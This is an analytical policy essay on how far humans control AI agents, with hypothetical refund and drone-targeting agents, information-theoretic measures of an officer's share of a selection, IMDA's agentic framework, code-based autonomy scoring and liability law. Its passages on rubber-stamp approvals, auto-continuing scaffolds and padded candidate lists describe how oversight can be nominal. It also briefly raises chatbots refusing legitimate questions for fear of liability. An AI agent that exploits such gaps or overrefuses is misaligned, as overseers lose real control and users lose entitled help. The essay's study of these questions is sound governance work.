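Empowerment measures the influence an agent could have, whether or not it uses it. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent uses all its actions equally often, they convey about 0.08 bits, because the unusual effect occurs 1% of the time. But its empowerment is one bit, because it could produce each effect half the time.

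An officer with a working "refuse" button has 1 bit of empowerment over each proposal, even after approving every proposal for a year. Empowerment therefore measures the authority to change an outcome, which California's privacy rules require of a reviewer. It doesn't measure whether the officer knows anything about the proposal, because an officer who couldn't see it would have the same 1 bit.

Recent work adapts the idea to people who share their surroundings with AI. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates a person's influence over a whole period, given how a nearby robot will behave. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses a model of human behaviour that can include what people know about the AI's actions, so it partly accounts for what they cannot see.

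*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program and leave the important design decisions to the programmer. A refund agent built this way might run the routine queries itself but ask the clerk which refund patterns should count as suspicious. That would give the clerk more influence than approving 31 closures at the end.

Another approach measures the influence a person exercises. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share of an outcome as

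human share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the outcome *Z*, in bits, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows everything the automation did. The share is 0 if the automation's output always determines the outcome, and 1 if the output gives no information about it.

They apply this to a simplified weapon that labels objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who has some independent information and makes the final decision. When the weapon is more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, the operator's share falls below 20%. The share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it. However, the model ignores time pressure, which is a large part of the difference between those two arrangements. It also assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the weapon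 is.

### Twelve bits of selection

The same mathematics can measure how much of a selection an agent made, though no law uses this measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planning agent starts with 4,096 vehicles, all equally likely to be chosen, and proposes one. Since 4,096 is 2¹², this is equivalent to halving the list twelve times, or 12 bits of selection.

An officer then approves or refuses. If the officer approves 99% of proposals, the decision contains on average

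−0.99 × log₂(0.99) − 0.01 × log₂(0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits

This is the most information the officer can add. The officer adds less if the agent can predict some of the refusals, for example because the officer always refuses vehicles near a hospital. Under Douer and Meyer's formula, the officer's share of the outcome is at most about 0.7%. At a 90% approval rate, the limit on the information added would be 0.47 bits, and it can never exceed 1 bit because the officer has only two options.

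The four versions of the planning agent then look quite different. The table covers a hypothetical case in which the agent sends one drone, 64 of the vehicles could reasonably count as "supporting this unit", and striking any of 2,048 might help keep the road open.

| What the officer contributes | Officer's bits | Agent's bits |
|---|---|---|
| A list of twelve vehicles, and the choice of which to strike | 8.4 to 12 | 0 to 3.6 |
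| Approval of one proposal, at a 99% approval rate | At most 0.08 | 12 |
| "Vehicles supporting this unit" | 6 | 6 |
| "Keep the road open until morning" | 1 | 11 |

The first row gives a range because the officer might ignore the agent's ranking or always pick the top vehicle. If the agent had drawn up the list of twelve itself, the officer would have contributed at most 3.6 bits.

The second and fourth rows are the most surprising. US policy classes the approved proposal as semi-autonomous and the intended effect as autonomous, yet the officer who approved the proposal may have done less of the selecting than the officer who specified the effect. An officer who accepts forty nominations with one click contributes an even smaller share. Choosing 40 vehicles out of 4,096 takes about 321 bits of information, and a single click on the whole list adds at most 1 bit.

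### Rare vetoes

The most serious objection is that a score in bits can greatly understate the importance of a rare veto. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 strikes, ten of which would kill civilians. One officer refuses exactly those ten, while another refuses ten at random and on average stops only a tenth of one such strike. Both officers approve 99% of the proposals, so both can score 0.08 bits.

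The average also doesn't show how much a single refusal contributes. If the officer refuses one case in a hundred, each refusal carries about 6.6 bits and each approval about 0.01. But bits measure only how surprising a decision is, not how much harm it prevents. An inspector would learn more about the officer's vetoes by planting proposals known to be bad, as the retailer could do with its clerk.

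A court should also not use bits to divide up blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by how much more likely an action made the outcome than an alternative would have, and they reduce it if the alternative was burdensome. If no drone can leave without approval, the officer who approved the strike on the lorry raised its probability from 0 to 1, however routine the click was. They also allow a court to use the probabilities the person should have known. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings, and an officer who never opens the list is in a similar position.

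### Padded lists and written criteria

The number of bits depends on the list of candidates, which someone can manipulate. If a developer expands the list to about a million vehicles by adding every parked car in the country, the agent's contribution rises from 12 to 20 bits, even though it does nothing different near the road. A developer can also make the officer look more involved by having the agent present one tank and eleven family cars. The officer would seem to contribute 3.6 bits by picking the tank, but almost any officer would make that choice, so the real contribution is close to zero.

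Goal-directedness scores have a similar weakness because they depend on which variables the tester includes. A regulator could limit the manipulation by defining the candidates in advance, for example as every vehicle the sensors detected in the approved area that night. The regulator would also have to drop the assumption that all candidates are equally likely, perhaps by checking how often officers given the same list choose differently.

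A person who writes the criteria has also done some of the selecting. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) gives a formula for measuring that person's contribution. It divides the information that the person's input shares with the output by the total information in the output. If the phrase "vehicles supporting this unit" makes a particular lorry 64 times more likely to be chosen, it contributed 6 of the output's 12 bits, or half.

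But that credit depends on how the agent interprets the words. It would be odd to credit the officer with half of the decision to strike the bakery's lorry. A fairer method would count only the vehicles that every reasonable reading rules out, as the table does.

### Good proposals and coin tosses

As with the retailer's clerk, a high approval rate may simply mean that the agent's proposals are good. Douer and Meyer's results support this objection, because even their perfectly rational operator contributes little when the automation is much better than the operator. They warn that keeping such a person involved can expose that person to blame for outcomes they hardly influenced.

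The objection rules out using bits to grade reviewers. If a law required an officer to contribute at least half a bit per proposal, a conscientious officer with a good agent would fail, while one who decided by coin toss would get the maximum score of 1 bit and reject half of the good proposals.

If the agent reduces 4,096 vehicles to one target and the officer rightly agrees, the agent has selected the target and the officer has checked the selection. A law could value that check and still count the selection as the agent's.

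## Definitions and rules that could replace the failing criteria

Measuring, in bits, how much of a decision an officer made can show that approving a target is different from choosing it, but nobody will do that calculation for every strike or account closure. Regulators need tests that an ordinary inspector can apply, even when the inspected company would prefer a different result.

### What a legal test has to do

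A weight limit on a bridge is a good model. An inspector can weigh a lorry before it crosses, a second inspector will get the same figure, and the owner gains nothing by calling the lorry a van. Weighing is also cheap, and weight is roughly what damages bridges. A test for language agents should have the same properties:

- An inspector can apply it before any harm occurs.
- It gives the same answer for the same deployment, whoever does the checking.
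- A company can't change the answer by renaming a part, redrawing the system's boundary or adding a button.
- It costs little enough to repeat whenever the agent changes.
- It tracks what the rule is for, such as protecting customers or civilians.

The existing criteria fail in different ways. A company can change the result of a test for human selection by adding an approval button. The EU's autonomy threshold gives consistent results, but they don't track risk. Formal scores of goal-directedness or influence can match a rule's purpose more closely, but they require a lot of resources and are easy to dispute.

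Not every rule needs all five properties. A court decides on compensation after the harm, so a liability rule doesn't need a test that works in advance. The properties can also conflict. Testing whether a clerk notices bad requests is harder to game than counting approval clicks, but it takes more work.

### Profiles instead of a single label

The word "autonomous" often has to cover several different things at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents separately on four of them, each from 0 to 5:

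- Autonomy is how far the system can act without outside direction. They adapted this scale from the levels of driving automation.
- Efficacy is how much the system can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people.
- Goal complexity runs from one simple goal to goals that the system must break into many parts or even set for itself.
- Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

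The Go program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both rated 3 for autonomy. A rule based on autonomy alone would therefore treat a board-game program the same as an agent that can operate a computer. The two differ in their ratings for efficacy and generality, with AlphaGo at 1 on both and Claude at 3.

The efficacy score combines the size of the system's effects with the kind of environment it works in. The environment can be simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that the system affects the outside world only through people. A minor effect in a physical environment and an intermediate effect in a mediated one both score 3.

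A thermostat has a minor effect in a physical environment, so it scores 3. A planning agent that sends drones by itself has at least an intermediate effect in a physical environment, so it scores 4 or more. If an engineer adds a button that the officer must press to approve each strike, the environment is, on a literal reading, now mediated, and the agent's score can fall to 3, the same as the thermostat's. The button therefore weakens this measure as well as the criterion of human selection.

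The refund agent doesn't fit any of the three environments when it closes accounts without a clerk. The shop isn't a simulation, the agent needs no human intermediary, and it handles no physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scheme as initial guidance that needs refinement. Adding a fourth category for digital systems would fix part of this problem.

Goal complexity separates the examples better. The thermostat scores 1, while the refund agent probably scores 4 because it has to break the goal "reduce fraudulent refunds" into searches, checks and closures.

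A profile, like an autonomy certificate, can become outdated when someone adds a tool to the agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not specify how much an agent must change before it needs a new profile, but they suggest reassessing each deployment regularly. Two inspectors could also rate the same system differently. A thermostat might score 1 for autonomy because it automates a single task, or 5 because it does its whole job without oversight.

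Profiles fit a rule's purpose better than a single label does, but they are too subjective to determine whether a legal duty applies. They are more useful for deciding which duties to write. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would match monitoring to an agent's autonomy and safety measures to its efficacy.

### Permissions and irreversible actions

An agent's permissions are easier to establish, because the scaffold has to enforce them. The refund agent, for example, either has access to the payment system or doesn't. *Mind the Gap* similarly argues that rules need to cover prompts, permissions, sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment) and the code that runs the agent, because these determine its autonomy.

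Singapore launched detailed guidance of this kind in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The May version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, takes account of comments from more than 60 companies. Following it is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents.

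IMDA acknowledges there is no consensus on what an AI agent is. It distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (its freedom to decide how to reach a goal). An agent that can search any file to diagnose a fault but can't change anything has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. In IMDA's risk assessment, autonomy affects how likely a mistake is, while the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions affect how much damage a mistake does.

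IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs, with permissions that expire and that it can't transfer. People should approve irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and software, not prompts, should enforce the limits wherever possible. As a rule of thumb, users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Extending that rule to the retailer's engineers would probably have stopped the one who connected the payment tool at 3:00, since engineers rarely have authority to compensate customers.

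One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might apply this. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

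Even here, it can be unclear whether an action is reversible. Dayos puts access requests in the safest group because it can undo them. It can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't make someone forget a confidential file they have already read.

A law would need thresholds where IMDA lists factors. For money, a regulator could limit the most that an agent can spend before a person reviews its work:

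maximum exposure = limit per payment × payments per day × days between reviews × number of agents with their own limit

If the refund agent is limited to 100 payments a day of £20 each and is reviewed weekly, it can pay out at most £14,000 between reviews, or £70,000 if five subagents each have their own limit. An inspector can work this out from the settings without deciding how autonomous the agent is.

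For other harms, the test could be whether a system can seriously and irreversibly harm someone before a person has looked at the evidence and used it to decide that particular case. A planning agent that sends drones to targets it nominated itself would meet this test, whether or not it counts as part of a weapon, which is the question the CSIS proposal is meant to settle. The homing missile wouldn't meet it, because the crew looked at the tank and chose it as the target.

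To stop companies from avoiding the test just by adding an approval button, the law could count an approval only if reviewers regularly catch bad requests that the company plants to check them. IMDA recommends a milder version, in which organisations audit human oversight and monitor how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond.

Permission tests work less well for agents that can use a browser or run code, because nearly all of them would pass unless the scaffold restricted which services they could reach.

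They can also miss harm from permissions that look harmless. An inspector who looked only for dangerous permissions would probably have ignored the refund agent's permission to edit a form, because it involves no payments and anyone can change the form back. But the longer form made 370 honest customers a week give up. If their refunds averaged £25, they lost £9,250 a week.

Finally, a permission test could cover ordinary software, such as a payroll program that pays thousands of people every month with hardly anyone reviewing each payment. A civilian law could exempt actions that follow from a written rule an inspector could apply by hand. Payroll would be exempt, but an instruction to "mark accounts that show signs of refund abuse" wouldn't, because someone has to interpret it. The exemption would be a mistake in a weapons law because it would cover landmines, which also follow a simple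 rule.

### Scoring autonomy from code

An inspector could check many permissions by reading the scaffold's code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tries this on ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents. It scores each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions the application can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, when it consults a person, and how well people can see what it is doing.

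Much of this information is in a few settings. One determines whether the agent's code runs in a container, which isolates it from the host computer to protect that computer. Another determines whether the agent always consults a person, consults one only about when to stop, or never consults one. Eight of the ten applications scored "higher" for actions because their agents could run code, and seven scored "higher" for never consulting a person.

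Reading an agent's code is safe and takes little effort because nobody has to run the agent. An inspector can also repeat the reading after every change, so this method is better suited to agents that can gain tools at any time.

Three researchers scored the applications, and Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement using Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, the attribute most needed for a permission test. Developers often write their own tools or add other frameworks, which makes it harder to tell what an agent can do. The low figure may partly be a statistical artefact, because kappa tends to fall when most cases receive the same score. Still, two inspectors who disagreed about an agent's actions could give the same retailer different legal duties.

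A setting can also be misleading. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" consult a person can continue after a delay if its developer has configured an automatic reply. The retailer's scaffold similarly lets a request through after ten minutes. An inspector who looked only at the "always" setting would give the agent the lowest autonomy score even if it was closing accounts when nobody was there to consult.

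Code inspection is best for establishing what an agent could do. It can't show how a model will interpret an instruction or whether a person reads the requests, so it is best to test separately how well people supervise the agent. Inspection also requires access to the company's code.

Cihon and colleagues also found that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight. A regulator might achieve more by persuading a few framework makers to choose cautious defaults than by inspecting thousands of retailers.

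### Liability rules that don't depend on autonomy

Permission tests are useful before harm occurs, but afterward it may not be legally necessary to determine how autonomous a system was. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* would use a scale of autonomy to help allocate liability, but California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, takes a simpler approach.

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, created by AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If a customer sues over £300 in lost store credit, the retailer can't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, and the court doesn't have to measure it.

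The section still defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", but the phrase matters little. A company that persuaded a court its agent wasn't AI would have to blame ordinary software instead, which would be little better as a defence.

The bill responded to a possible future problem more than an existing one. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for senators, found no examples of defendants who succeeded with this defence. It did describe an attempt in Canada, where a chatbot wrongly told an Air Canada passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal had no law like AB 316, so existing law may often lead to the same result.

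Business groups feared that the bill would keep out all evidence about how an AI system worked. Legislators amended it to make clear that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The retailer could blame a courier's faulty tracking data, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

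Developers' main remaining way to avoid liability is to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that they shouldn't escape liability just because the particular chain of events was new or obscure. This seems right, since customers know even less about how the agent works. But AB 316 doesn't settle whether unforeseeability excuses developers, and a customer must still prove the other elements of an ordinary claim.

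The EU's revised rules on defective products also avoid using autonomy as a criterion. The new directive extends the definition of a product to software, according to a European Parliament summary, and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) notes that it also requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect in some cases. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after its sale affects its safety, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*.

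An injured person therefore doesn't have to show how independently the software acted. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but excludes purely financial losses. It would help someone whose heating agent caused a fire, but probably not a customer who lost store credit.

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes a more general solution. Many laws depend on what someone intended, so a company might escape them by using a program that has no intentions. Under the proposal, the law would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. It would also hold the people who design and use the programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care.

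Under this presumption, as under oblique intent, a court does not need to identify the refund agent's aim. Unlike oblique intent, the presumption requires only that a reasonable person would have foreseen the loss of honest customers, whether or not the agent expected it.

Ayres and Balkin's justification is that laws depend on a person's actual state of mind partly to protect human freedom, and today's programs have no such freedom to protect. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required proof that the speaker understood the threatening nature of his online messages, because a stricter law might frighten people out of lawful speech.

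This can make the law stricter for AI than for people. In the United States, a newspaper that prints a falsehood about a politician is liable only if it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The designer of a chatbot that produced the same falsehood could be liable for mere carelessness. Fear of liability might lead designers to make chatbots refuse legitimate questions about politicians.

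A more modest principle in the same article is easier to defend: people shouldn't be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. A court could ask whether the retailer would be liable if a clerk had closed the same account on the same evidence. This comparison works less well when many copies of an agent make the same mistake at once.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead proposes a set of factors for deciding when particular legal doctrines should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. This could fit individual doctrines better than a simple presumption, but it would give lawyers more to argue about.

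Mukherjee and Chang (2025) argue in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* that human and machine contributions can become impossible to separate, so the law may have to treat them as equivalent. This is another reason to avoid measuring autonomy. The argument is convincing for a report that a person and an agent have rewritten together twenty times, but less so for the refund agent, because a log can show who wrote an instruction and which agent first named a customer.

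All of these liability rules depend on there being someone to hold liable. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through people whom courts can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no identifiable person in that role. IMDA recommends linking each agent's identity to a user, a department or a supervising agent, but a supervising agent can't pay compensation, so it must in turn be linked to a person or an organisation.

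### The case for keeping the present definitions

Legislators could reasonably leave the existing definitions alone, because general wording often lasts longer than a list of today's components. A law that named scaffolds and tool calls might look dated within five years. The term "electronic agent" from 1999 still works for contracts made by language agents, although its drafters had much simpler programs in mind.

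Guidance can also settle hard cases faster than legislation. European data protection authorities interpreted "solely" to mean without competent human oversight, and the Pentagon could specify how tightly bounded a target group must be.

New categories would bring their own disputes. Lawyers would argue about whether an action was irreversible, whether a harm was serious and whether a clerk's click made an environment "mediated". If a duty applied only to "agents", companies would have a reason to call their products assistants or workflows.

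These are good reasons to keep broad definitions that only establish which systems a law covers, such as the EU's definition of an AI system. The reasons are weaker when a duty depends on the failing criterion, because guidance can't easily reverse an answer that the text makes clear, such as the one for the forty nominations. Britain and California also wrote stronger conditions on human involvement into their rules instead of relying on guidance alone.

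A legislature can avoid much of the dispute over new categories by changing what triggers a duty instead of changing the definition. The EU could keep its definition of an AI system and require a tested review before any such system takes certain irreversible actions, without having to define an agent. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) predicts that AB 316 will hold up as technology evolves. If it does, that will probably be mainly because the rule works without measuring autonomy.

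### Comparing the tests on four machines

The table uses the versions of the two agents that are hardest to classify. A clerk approves the refund agent's closures without reading them, and an officer accepts the planning agent's forty nominations with one click. The thermostat keeps a room at 19 degrees, and the missile's crew has picked out one tank. Each cell shows the result of applying that criterion alone, even where a law would exclude the machine for another reason. The profiles are estimates based on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's descriptions of each level.

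| Test | Retailer's agent | Planning agent | Thermostat | Homing missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person select the target? (US directive) | Yes, by clicking | Yes, by clicking | No target | Yes |
| Is it solely automated? (GDPR, read literally) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Is human involvement meaningful? (Britain and California) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does it have some independence from people? (EU AI Act) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
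| Is its objective human-defined? (US Code) | Yes, read loosely | Yes, read loosely | Yes | Yes |
| Does it act on its own interpretation of an intended effect? (British doctrine, amended) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is it predictable? | Depends on what one predicts | Depends on what one predicts | Yes | Mostly |
| Profile: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | 3, 3, 4, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 2 | 1 or 5, 3, 1, 1 | 1, 4, 1, 1 |
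| Can it do serious, irreversible harm before a tested review? | Yes | Yes | No | No, the crew chose the tank |
| Can a defendant blame its autonomy? (AB 316) | No | No | Not AI, but blaming it wouldn't help | No, if it counts as AI |
| Is it a product? (revised EU directive) | Yes, if a company sells it | Yes, if a company sells it | Yes | Yes |
| Who must take reasonable care? (Ayres and Balkin's approach) | The retailer and its suppliers | The military and its suppliers | The owner and maker | The military and maker |

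Read literally, "solely automated" covers only the thermostat, which is the strangest result. The US directive's criterion groups the planning agent with the missile, even though the missile's crew looked at the target and the officer did not read the agent's list.

Requiring meaningful human involvement distinguishes both agents from the missile but not from the thermostat. That is good enough in data protection law, which applies only to decisions with significant effects on people. The criteria of some independence and human-defined objectives do not distinguish any of these systems from the others.

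The amended British doctrine and the test of irreversible harm both separate the two agents from the two older machines, but they would classify some other machines differently. An agent told to "keep my inbox manageable" would meet the British definition because it acts on its own interpretation of that aim. If it can only move emails between folders, it would fail the test of irreversible harm because it can do little lasting damage. A landmine would meet only the test of irreversible harm, since it can kill someone without any review but interprets nothing. For a duty meant to prevent harm, the test of irreversible harm gives the better answer in both cases.

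The agents' profiles differ from those of the older machines mainly in goal complexity. A regulator who considered only efficacy would rank the missile above the planning agent that can order forty strikes.

The three liability rules produce similar results for all four machines because they are meant to identify who is responsible, not to classify machines. They also have little effect on the two military examples, since civilian courts rarely hear claims over combat. They can't replace a review before a weapon enters service.

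Changing the human's role also affects the tests differently. If an engineer removes the officer's button, the answer under the US directive changes from yes to no. The result of the irreversible-harm test stays the same, because a click made without reading never counted under that test. If the clerk instead gets twelve minutes per closure and reliably catches planted mistakes, the refund agent no longer meets the irreversible-harm test for account closures.
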